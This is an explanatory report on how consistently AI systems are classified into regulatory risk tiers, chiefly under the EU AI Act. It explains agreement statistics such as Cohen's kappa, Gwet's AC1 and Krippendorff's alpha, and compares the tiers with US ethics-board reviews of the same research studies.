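# How reliably organizations sort AI deployments into risk tiers

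## What risk tiers are and who assigns them

A risk tier is a category of risk that determines which duties apply to an AI system or a research study. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers, as do the Canadian and US governments' rules for their own agencies and some companies' internal policies. Tiers are meant to impose heavy duties on uses that could do serious harm and few or none on the rest. The organization that builds or uses an AI system usually assigns its tier. If two organizations would place the same system in different tiers, the duties that apply depend on which of them classifies it.

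One language model could rank job applicants, file their CVs and help them rewrite those CVs, but the EU's AI Act treats these uses differently. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains the differences on the *Employment* page of its AI Act help site. Software that scores CVs against a job description and gives a recruiter a list of the five best candidates is high-risk. This holds even though the recruiter can override the list, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. A tool that files the contents of the same CVs in a searchable database is exempt because it has no material effect on who gets the job. A tool that candidates use to rewrite their own CVs for a vacancy falls outside the hiring rules entirely.

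The maker of the filing tool has to do little more than record in writing why the exemption applies and register the tool in an EU database. If the tool starts to rank people, its maker has many more duties. Under the Act, the provider is the organization that develops a system and puts it on the market. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces what the provider of a high-risk system must do: put the system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before sale, sign a declaration that it conforms, affix the CE mark, register it, keep its logs and correct faults. The provider also needs a risk management system and technical documentation. The employer, which the Act calls the deployer, must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article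 26* text. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that deployers must inform the people the system helps make decisions about. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

If the vendor then adds a feature that infers applicants' emotions from their faces or voices, the product moves up again, into the prohibited tier. Article 5 of the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission reads "workplace" to include recruitment. Documentation cannot make that feature lawful, and the maximum fine rises to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

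A tier belongs to a deployment, meaning an AI system put to a particular use in a particular setting, and the same software can be several deployments. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs has given it a new, high-risk purpose, and Article 25 then treats the employer, rather than the original vendor, as the provider. The vendor must help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system.

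### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview presents the law as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act sets out the top tier, which consists of banned practices. The Commission counts nine, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build face recognition databases. The ninth, which lawmakers added in 2026, covers systems that generate sexual imagery of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system that exploits people's vulnerabilities is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that somebody must therefore estimate that likelihood for the particular system.

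Two separate routes lead to the high-risk tier, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the text of both. The first runs through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it meets two conditions together:

- it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product (medical devices, lifts and toys are examples);
- that product needs a conformity assessment by a third party before sale.

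AI in a surgical robot can enter the high-risk tier this way. The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Point 4(a) covers the applicant-ranking tool. A listed system is high-risk unless its provider concludes that it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). That exemption covers the CV-filing tool.

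In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product route. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, where the AI requirements apply to a product mainly through its own sector's legislation, so an unaltered industrial robot can come under different rules.

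Article 50 sets out the transparency duties. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, generated images, audio, video and text must carry machine-readable marks, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. The Commission's pyramid presents these duties as the "limited risk" level, a simplification that can mislead. Gasiola argued in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) that the duties run in parallel with the risk levels instead of forming their own. Article 50 supports this reading because it applies whatever the system's risk class, as Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* notes. For example, a chatbot that interviews applicants and scores their answers is high-risk under Annex III and must also disclose that it is an AI system.

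Overlapping tiers make it harder to measure how consistently people classify AI systems. If a survey offers four labels and allows one answer, a respondent who calls the interview chatbot "high risk" and another who calls it "limited risk" count as disagreeing, even though the duties of both tiers apply. Scholars also disagree on the number of tiers. Gasiola and colleagues use three, leaving out limited risk. In the earlier article, Gasiola had also proposed a separate "non-high-risk" level for systems that Annex III covers but that pose no significant risk, because a few rules apply to those systems and not to ordinary software.

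Any system the other provisions don't cover is minimal risk and carries almost no mandatory duties. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter, with duties that depend on the model's capabilities. If an application is built on one of these models, its tier still depends on how it is used.

Lawmakers did part of the classifying in advance when they drew up the lists. Gasiola calls this an abstract risk assessment because it deals with kinds of systems and cannot account for the details of any one of them. The provider does most of the concrete assessment, and the deployer assesses its own use where the Act requires it. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page, the concrete assessment begins with the intended purpose, which is the use the provider says the system is meant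 for. For the uses in Annex III, no authority has to approve the chosen tier before the product goes on sale, but national authorities can ask for the reasoning behind an exemption afterwards. Gasiola observes that a provider that cannot tell which tier applies must either comply with the stricter rules, perhaps needlessly, or risk a violation.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, most would have started on 2 August 2026. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed to defer them. Parliament formally approved the deferral on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The resulting regulation is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July.

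According to the July regulation's recitals, the delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which are supposed to tell providers how to comply in practice. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The timeline gives the same deferred dates as the regulation.

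| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
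| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities |

The last row comes from a rule about systems already on the market. A high-risk system sold before the relevant start date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although public-sector systems must comply by the 2030 deadline even without such a change. In 2028, two identical ranking tools could therefore be in the same tier, but only the one sold after the start date would have to meet the Act's requirements for that tier.

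Few organizations have yet faced the consequences of a high-risk classification under the Act. Enforcement is further along for the Act's bans and transparency duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement that it would start enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

### Three ways to write a tier rule

The European rule for stand-alone systems is essentially a list of uses, set out in Annex III. The classifier (the person, committee or program that assigns the tier) compares the system's intended purpose with the entries on that list. Lawmakers did most of the weighing of harms when they wrote it.

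Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. The total score from the answers determines which of four impact levels the system receives. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as those for outside review of the system and human involvement in the decision.

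Under a memorandum that the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, a federal agency's AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum also lists purposes that are presumed to meet this standard, such as running the safety-critical functions of dams and power grids. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

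Each design leaves room for disagreement at a different point. With a list, two classifiers can differ over whether a use matches an entry. A questionnaire divides the judgment into smaller questions, and identical answers always produce the same level, so classifiers can reach different levels only by answering differently. A general standard leaves the most to the individual classifier, who has to decide what makes an effect "significant" or a basis "principal". In practice the designs overlap. The US standard comes with a list, and the EU list has an exemption that depends on a general test of significant risk, so a study that found good agreement on one part of either rule would not show good agreement on the other part.

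### Exempt, expedited and full-board review

AI risk tiers are too new for there to be much evidence on how consistently people apply them. Medical and social research has had a comparable scheme for decades. In the United States, an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB), generally has to review research on human participants that the federal government funds or regulates. The main set of rules, the Common Rule, sorts studies into three tracks.

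Exempt studies fall into a few categories that regulators consider safe enough to leave largely alone, such as many anonymous surveys and ordinary classroom research. In expedited review, the middle tier, the board's chair or an experienced member the chair picks can approve a study without a meeting, but only the full board can reject a study. To qualify for expedited review, a study must involve no more than minimal risk and use only procedures on a list published by the Department of Health and Human Services. The list includes magnetic resonance imaging but not X-rays, and it allows blood draws of up to 550 millilitres in eight weeks from healthy adults of sufficient weight. All other studies go to the full board, which debates them at a meeting and decides by majority vote.

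Much of the sorting depends on the phrase "minimal risk". Under the Common Rule, a study is minimal risk when the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. This classification affects more than the review track. A board may waive informed consent only if the study is minimal risk, among other conditions. For research on children that offers them no direct benefit, a board can ordinarily approve at most a "minor increase" over minimal risk, and anything beyond that has to go to the federal government.

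Like the AI Act, the research scheme combines a list with a general judgment about risk, and turns that judgment into a category with fixed procedural consequences. It is useful for comparison because many institutions have applied it to the same studies. For many years, a study running at twenty hospitals typically went before twenty boards, each of which applied the same federal text to the same protocol (the document that describes the study's methods) and reached its own decision. Investigators could then collect and compare the decisions. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies that span several US institutions have had to use a single board, so much of this evidence is from before then.

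One large difference from the AI Act is that an ethics board is separate from the researcher whose study it judges, and a member with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. The separation has limits, since many boards belong to the researcher's own university or hospital, and the Common Rule does not say who must decide that a study is exempt. Federal officials have long recommended that investigators not make that decision about their own work, because of the conflict of interest. Under the AI Act, that conflict is normal for the uses in Annex III, because the company that would bear the cost of the higher tier first decides whether its product belongs there.

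Results from ethics boards are therefore the most direct evidence about one source of inconsistency, the difficulty of applying a general text to a particular case. They are weaker evidence about the effect of self-interest, which does not necessarily make AI classifications vary more. If every provider leans toward the lower tier, providers may agree closely with one another and still be wrong.

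## How agreement between classifiers is measured

Agreement is the degree to which classifiers give the same case the same tier. The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the number of cases two classifiers put in the same tier divided by the number they both judged, expressed as a percentage. Researchers usually also report a statistic that corrects for chance, because two people guessing would still match some of the time. The correction can be large when few of the cases are high-risk.

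### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers sort the same 100 AI systems into "high-risk" and "not high-risk". Each calls ten systems high-risk, but only five appear on both lists.

| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high-risk | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not high-risk | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 systems, so percent agreement is 90%. Of those 90 systems, 85 are ones that neither reviewer called high-risk. Of the 15 systems that at least one reviewer called high-risk, they agree on only 5. For the other 10, the provider's duties would depend on which reviewer classified the system.

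Percent agreement also makes studies hard to compare. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that it tends to be higher when there are fewer categories or when one category is much more common than the rest. Two people who pick tiers at random will match half the time if there are two tiers, but only a quarter of the time if there are four. If there are two tiers and 95% of cases belong to one of them, two people who each randomly assigned 95% of cases to that tier would match on 90.5% of cases, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than guessing.

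Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, adjusts for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the proportion of deployments on which the classifiers agree. Pe is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree by chance if each used every tier as often as they actually did but chose independently of the other. The numerator is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse.

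In the example, Po is 0.90. Each reviewer calls 10% of the systems high-risk, so by chance both would choose "high-risk" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of systems and "not high-risk" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. Pe is their sum, 0.82.

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

### Rare tiers and the critics of kappa

Kappa would be much higher if the two tiers were the same size. If each reviewer had called 50 systems high-risk, with 45 in common, they would still agree on 90 systems, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

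Some statisticians regard this sensitivity as a defect. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a table in which two raters judge whether 125 people have some trait. Both answer yes for 118 people and they disagree on the other seven, so they agree on 94% of cases, yet a close relative of kappa is −0.03. Gwet also shows that kappa varies with the mix of cases even when the raters' skill stays the same. Two reviewers who each correctly classify 95% of the systems in each tier, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree on 90.5% of systems whatever the mix. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 if half the systems are truly high-risk, 0.61 if a tenth are and 0.45 if a twentieth are.

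Artstein and Poesio think the lower values are justified. In their view, reliability requires an ability to tell the categories apart, and people can agree often without that ability when one category is very common. A reviewer who called all 100 systems "not high-risk" without reading any files would agree 90% of the time with a colleague who flagged ten, and kappa would be 0. The drop in kappa for the two 95%-accurate reviewers also reflects a real problem. When only one system in twenty is truly high-risk, about half of the systems each reviewer flags are false alarms. In Gwet's table of 125 people, there was also no one whom the raters agreed to classify as "no".

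Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Gwet assumes that chance agreement happens only when at least one rater is guessing, and that raters guess on only some cases. A guess between two categories has a one-in-two chance of matching. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the categories, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of cases they put in one of the two. Multiplying by one half gives Pe = 2p(1 − p). For the 100 systems, Pe is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, compared with 0.82 for kappa, and AC1 is 0.88, twice kappa.

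In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) object that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two independent raters would *disagree*. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one tier comes to dominate, while kappa falls. The third row below shows their example of two raters who each have a 90:10 split and agree as little as that split allows. The other rows apply the same formulas to the cases above.

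| How two reviewers flag 100 systems as high-risk | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each, 45 in common | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 each, 5 in common | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 10 each, none in common | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| One flags 10, the other flags none | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The last two rows show a serious problem with using AC1 on risk tiers. The reviewers in both cases never agree that a system is high-risk, yet the AC1 values of 0.76 and 0.89 suggest strong agreement.

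Another alternative, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. With two tiers, 90% agreement always gives 0.80. With four it gives 0.87, even if nobody ever used the two extra tiers, and Artstein and Poesio criticize the coefficient for this. Gwet's handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* dismisses the objection on the grounds that a researcher who adds dummy categories to raise a score is committing malpractice. However, a study could raise its score unintentionally by offering all four levels of the EU pyramid for a sample that contains nothing close to a banned practice.

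Researchers still disagree about which statistic to use. Zec and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend one such as AC1 whenever one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, conclude that the coefficients measure different things and that none is right for every purpose. They advise researchers to choose the main coefficient before seeing the results, and to report at least one other along with the raw agreement and how common each label was. For risk tiers, the raw counts are probably the most useful, because anyone can see from them how many systems each reviewer flagged and how many both flagged.

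No coefficient can make up for a sample without high-risk cases. If neither reviewer rates any system high-risk, chance agreement is 100% and the formula for kappa divides by zero. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for evaluating AI-generated answers, points out that AC1 still has a value then. That value would be a perfect 1, even though the reviewers had not shown they could recognize a high-risk system.

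### Groups of classifiers and missing ratings

To measure agreement among more than two classifiers, the statistician Joseph Fleiss proposed in 1971 counting the pairs that agree. If two of three companies call a system high-risk and the third does not, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement on that system is one third. Po is the average of these figures over all the systems. Pe is calculated from all the group's judgments combined. If 30% of them were "high-risk" and the other 70% were not, Pe is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa, and it works as well for three companies as for the 188 ethics board chairs who answered one survey on research risks.

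Estimating chance agreement from everyone's combined choices changes the score when some organizations are stricter than others. Suppose company A flags 30 of 100 systems and company B flags 10, all of them also flagged by A. The companies agree on 80 systems. Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from each company's own rate, is 0.41. The combined method gives 0.38 because it makes no allowance for the difference in strictness. Artstein and Poesio recommend the combined method for finding out whether another classifier would have reached the same result, which is the question that matters for AI tiers. They add that the gap between the two methods is usually small and shrinks as the number of classifiers grows.

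A group's average agreement can be the same whether one company disagrees with all the others or they all disagree with each other a little. Fleiss's method counts only how many classifiers chose each tier, not which ones, so readers need the individual results as well. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* also recommends calculating kappa separately for each category, because weak agreement in one may not show in the overall figure.

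Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Here, Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. When every classifier has judged every case and all disagreements count equally, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Alpha is more flexible, however. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), it works with any number of observers, small samples, ordered scales and incomplete data. This helps when companies classify only the systems they know, because alpha can use whatever pairs of judgments exist. A system that only one company classified forms no pair, so it drops out of the calculation.

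### Ordered and overlapping tiers

The statistics described so far treat all disagreements alike. If one reviewer calls a system minimal risk, kappa is the same whether the other calls it high-risk or prohibited. Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968 so that researchers could count some disagreements as worse than others, and alpha also allows this. Both compare the observed weighted disagreement with the amount expected by chance.

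Suppose two reviewers sort the same 100 systems into risk tiers, and each rates 75 minimal, 17 high-risk and 8 prohibited. They disagree on 14 systems. In ten cases one reviewer chooses minimal and the other high-risk, and in four one chooses high-risk and the other prohibited. Plain kappa is 0.65. If a one-tier difference counts half as much as a two-tier difference, weighted kappa is 0.73.

That figure is higher, but ten of the 14 disagreements were about whether the high-risk duties apply at all. Equal steps make sense for a scheme like Canada's four impact levels, where the requirements get stricter from one level to the next. In the AI Act, most duties begin at the line between minimal and high risk. Counting disagreements across that line in full lowers weighted kappa to 0.69. A provider could argue that the line between high-risk and prohibited matters just as much, since it decides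 whether the product can be sold. Counting the other four disagreements, which cross that line, in full as well gives plain kappa again.

There is no purely statistical way to choose between these weights. Warrens (2013) compared seven versions of weighted kappa for three-category scales and found that they measure the same thing to different extents, so the same value means something different in each version. A study that reports weighted kappa should therefore state its weights and preferably fix them before anyone classifies a system.

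Overlapping tiers, like those of the interview chatbot, need a different method. Researchers can ask reviewers to tick every set of duties that applies, rather than choose a single label. Menzner and Leidner's framework compares the answers one label at a time and counts agreement when both reviewers tick a label or both leave it blank. They warn that irrelevant labels inflate the result. If a questionnaire on hiring software also asked whether each product was a safety component of a lift, reviewers would agree on every "no" and the raw score would rise.

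### Agreement and accuracy

Accuracy is how closely the assigned tiers match a reference answer. Classifiers can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If ten companies that sell software for ranking job applicants each decide that their product is exempt from the high-risk tier because a recruiter can override the ranking, their agreement is 100%. But the European Commission treats such software as high-risk despite the override, so their accuracy is zero. Artstein and Poesio make the same point about two witnesses to an event, who may share a prejudice and both be mistaken.

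Disagreement limits the average accuracy of two reviewers. If each system has one correct tier and there are only two tiers, exactly one reviewer is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 10 of 100 systems, their average accuracy can be anywhere from 5%, if they are wrong about all 90 systems on which they agree, to 95%, if they are right about all 90.

Accuracy, like percent agreement, is misleading when a tier is rare. If 10 of 100 systems are high-risk, a reviewer who flags no systems is still 90% accurate. It is more informative to measure how many of the 10 high-risk systems the reviewer flagged and how many of the flagged systems were high-risk.

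Measuring accuracy also requires someone to know the right answer. A boundary case, meaning a system close to the line between two tiers, may have no authoritative answer until a regulator or court gives one. In *Tough Decisions?*, a Delft experiment on classifying AI systems, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023) therefore scored accuracy only for cases that the AI Act itself covers, but measured agreement on harder ones too. Studies of agreement don't need an answer key, but they don't show who is right.

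### Verbal labels

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. In the most widely used scale, which Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents their scale alongside another, in which the lowest band is "poor" and the 0.61–0.80 band is "good".

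Some fields are much stricter. Artstein and Poesio report that content analysts, who code texts for research, generally want at least 0.80 and accept values between 0.67 and 0.80 only for tentative conclusions. Klaus Krippendorff, whose work these limits come from, later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". The two reviewers' kappa in the 100-system example counts as "moderate" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale but falls well short of the content analysts' minimum. Their AC1 of 0.88 would count as "almost perfect" on the same scale, but Vach and Gerke warn against using the scale for AC1 because it was made for kappa.

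None of the scales accounts for the consequences of a disagreement. A kappa of 0.70 might be high enough for deciding which systems a company should look at again, but too low if a single unchecked judgment determines whether a product needs a conformity assessment.

### What a good study reports

A study should report the number of cases and a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the result might have varied with a different sample. With 100 systems, the example's kappa of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73, by the usual large-sample approximation, so the true figure could be "slight" or "substantial". With 1,000 systems in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.35 to 0.54. A kappa significantly above zero is, by itself, weak evidence of reliability, since anyone applying a written rule should do better than guessing.

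Published confidence intervals for agreement among groups of classifiers may be wrong. Gwet showed in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that a variance formula used in SPSS and other popular software is not valid for calculating them. For alpha, researchers can use bootstrapping, which recalculates it many times on random resamples of the cases. Intervals that reflect only the choice of cases do not cover the choice of classifiers, so having two companies classify more systems does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from studying only two companies.

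The choice of cases affects the result at least as much as their number. The same reviewers will show high agreement on textbook examples such as spam filters and low agreement on boundary cases. According to Gwet's handbook chapter, a "true" kappa exists only for a defined population of cases, which researchers often neglect to define. A random sample of a company's systems is representative but may include hardly any high-risk ones. Adding more high-risk systems better tests whether reviewers agree on which systems are high-risk, but it usually gives a higher kappa than the company's normal work would, so researchers who do this need to disclose it.

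Finally, the classifiers have to work independently. Krippendorff's requirements, as Artstein and Poesio describe them, are that at least three people, chosen by stated criteria, follow written instructions fixed in advance and do not consult each other. Long-term colleagues are a poor choice because they may agree out of shared habits that aren't in the instructions. Two companies advised by the same law firm could have the same problem. Their matching tiers would show that the firm is consistent, but not that another company reading the same rule would reach the same answer.

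## How ethics boards rated the risk of identical studies

American ethics boards sort research by risk under the same federal rules, so researchers can test the boards' consistency by giving many of them the same study. In a 2002 telephone survey, Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) asked the chairs of 188 boards to place each of 11 medical procedures in one of three risk tiers (*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*). A single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority of chairs rated "minimal risk". When whole boards reviewed one real protocol, they also disagreed about how much scrutiny it needed, though they disagreed less about whether the study could go ahead.

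### Eleven procedures and 188 chairs

The three tiers were minimal risk, a minor increase over minimal risk, and anything above that. A board cannot approve a study in the highest tier unless the study offers the children a direct benefit. For research without such a benefit, a minimal-risk study normally needs only one parent's permission and the child's assent. A study with a minor increase in risk must meet extra conditions, including permission from both parents where possible.

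Four in five chairs had served on a board for at least six years, and 91% described themselves as very or moderately familiar with the federal rules for research on children. Shah and colleagues asked them to imagine each procedure performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research, except in one question about ill children who had already had many lumbar punctures (a needle in the lower back to draw spinal fluid). The table shows how many chairs chose each tier. The last column gives the percentage of all possible pairs of chairs that chose the same tier.

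| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 152 | 32 | 2 | 70% |
| Magnetic resonance imaging, no sedation | 90 | 66 | 17 | 42% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 83 | 55 | 36 | 37% |
| Allergy skin test | 43 | 81 | 51 | 36% |
| Weekly blood draw for six months | 28 | 96 | 60 | 40% |
| Electromyography (a test of muscle activity) | 17 | 83 | 77 | 42% |
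| Antibiotic dose with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 13 | 56 | 111 | 48% |
| First test in children of a drug found safe in 500 adults | 9 | 43 | 122 | 55% |
| Lumbar puncture, sedated, healthy children | 6 | 23 | 154 | 72% |
| Lumbar puncture, unsedated, healthy children | 4 | 30 | 147 | 69% |
| Lumbar puncture, unsedated, ill children | 11 | 60 | 105 | 47% |

The chairs split most evenly over allergy skin testing. Of all 188, 23% rated it minimal risk, 43% a minor increase and 27% more than that, and the rest answered "don't know". If the test offered no benefit to the child, two thirds of the chairs had put it in a tier that their boards could approve, and more than a quarter in a tier that their boards would have to refuse. Magnetic resonance imaging is on the federal list of procedures that can qualify for expedited review, yet only 48% of the chairs rated it minimal risk.

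### Fleiss' kappa for the survey

Shah and colleagues reported percentages but no agreement statistic. The Fleiss' kappa below is this report's own calculation from their published counts. It excludes "don't know" answers, about 5% of the total.

Take allergy skin testing. The 175 chairs who chose a tier form 175 × 174 / 2 = 15,225 pairs. The number of pairs in which both chairs chose the same tier is:

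- minimal risk: 43 × 42 / 2 = 903
- minor increase: 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240
- more than a minor increase: 51 × 50 / 2 = 1,275

Together that is 5,418 agreeing pairs, or 36% of the total. People picking among three tiers at random would agree 33% of the time.

Repeating these steps for the other ten procedures gives the last column of the table. The average over all 11 is the observed agreement, Po = 0.506. The chance agreement, Pe, is calculated from all 1,963 of the chairs' ratings, of which 456 (23.2%) were "minimal", 625 (31.8%) were "minor increase" and 882 (44.9%) were "more than a minor increase". Pe is the sum of the squares of these shares, 0.054 + 0.101 + 0.202 = 0.357.

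kappa = (0.506 − 0.357) / (1 − 0.357) = 0.149 / 0.643 = 0.23

Some procedures have more pairs than others because the number of "don't know" answers varied. Weighting each procedure by its number of pairs gives a kappa of 0.24. Both values are "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and far below the 0.67 that content analysts want for even tentative conclusions. The choice of statistic makes little difference here (Gwet's AC1 is 0.27) because the chairs used all three tiers often.

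Weighted kappa is about 0.32 if a one-tier difference counts half as much as a two-tier difference. Some chairs who disagreed were only one tier apart, but that difference can still stop a study, because research without direct benefit can't go ahead if it is rated in the top tier. Two chairs would agree 65% of the time on whether a procedure belongs in that tier, and kappa for that question is about 0.30.

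The chairs agreed least on the middle tier, "a minor increase over minimal risk". Its kappa is only 0.07, barely better than chance, compared with about 0.35 for "minimal risk". Part of the drop is because a middle tier has two boundaries to get wrong. The federal rules also define minimal risk but not how large an increase counts as "minor".

These figures depend on which procedures the chairs rated. Without the single blood draw, the easiest case, kappa falls from 0.23 to 0.17. A board's ordinary work probably includes many easy cases and fewer lumbar punctures in healthy children, so two boards might agree more often than the survey suggests. The survey is better evidence about agreement on cases where people could reasonably differ. An organization rating AI systems would most want to know whether another would reach the same answer in cases like these.

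### Checking the chairs' ratings against known risks

Shah and colleagues could check the answers to a few questions against a benchmark outside the survey. The federal definition of minimal risk includes the risks of daily life. They put a child's risk of dying on a car trip across town in rush hour at roughly 1 in 100,000, the same as the risk of death in the antibiotic study. Yet 59% of the chairs placed that study in the top risk tier, and only 7% called it minimal risk.

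The definition also covers routine medical tests such as allergy skin testing, but 70% of the chairs rated that test above minimal risk. They may have been thinking of children's anxiety rather than physical injury, and Shah and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which ratings were mistaken. Chairs could also reasonably dispute whether the risk of a daily car trip, which most families accept because they need the trip, is a fair standard for the risk a child takes for research.

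The chairs also disagreed about what counts as a direct benefit to the child. A board can approve research in the top risk tier if it offers the prospect of one. Sixty percent of the chairs counted psychological counselling that the study did not require, and about half counted free examinations or medicines. One in ten counted payment, although federal guidance said that boards should not. Two boards that agreed on a study's risk could still have reached opposite decisions if only one saw a direct benefit.

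The chairs answered by telephone and could not consult colleagues or read a full protocol, and Shah and colleagues did not give them the definition of minimal risk before they rated the procedures. Discussion with a full board might have corrected some unusual answers. But in expedited review, too, the chair or one experienced member decides without a meeting. The chairs were also in a similar position to a company's compliance officer who has to classify a new AI tool from a short description.

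### The level of review for one protocol

Real boards also disagreed when investigators had to submit one protocol to every hospital in a study. Green and colleagues did this in 2006 with an observational study they had designed to qualify for expedited review. Of the 43 Veterans Affairs medical centers involved, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required review by the full board, one exempted it although it did not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky. The law professor Christopher Robertson quotes these results in *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*.

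Larson's group had a similar experience with a study of working conditions and infections in intensive care units. The study used a survey of nurses, past Medicare data on patients and hospital administrative records such as staffing ratios. *A survey of IRB process in 68 U.S. hospitals* (Larson, Bratts and colleagues, 2004) compared how the participating hospitals handled the application. According to Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, 14 hospitals considered the study exempt, 12 required full review and most of the others gave it expedited review. Larson's group thought expedited review was correct under the federal criteria. Nearly as many hospitals applied more scrutiny than that as applied less.

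*Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, 2003) reported the decisions of 31 boards on the third study, in genetics. According to Robertson, the boards' ratings of its risk ranged from minimal to high, and seven boards used expedited review while 24 held a full review.

| Study | Exempt | Expedited | Full board | Pairs that agree |
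|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues, 43 sites | 1 | 10 | 31, plus one rejection | 56% |
| Larson and colleagues, 68 hospitals | 14 | Most of the rest | 12 | About 44% |
| McWilliams and colleagues, 31 boards | 0 | 7 | 24 | 64% |

The last column uses the same pair-counting as before, with the rejection in Green's study as a separate category. The figure for Larson's study is approximate because two of the hospitals had no ethics board, so an administrator approved the protocol instead. Two other pairs of hospitals each shared one submission.

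Kappa is not useful for any of these studies because each used only one protocol. With one protocol, the same votes determine both observed and chance agreement, and the formula gives a number just below zero for any split. For Green's 43 sites, it is −0.02. A study needs several protocols of different kinds to show whether boards can tell low-risk research from high-risk research. Each of these three studies shows only how often two boards would have treated its one protocol alike.

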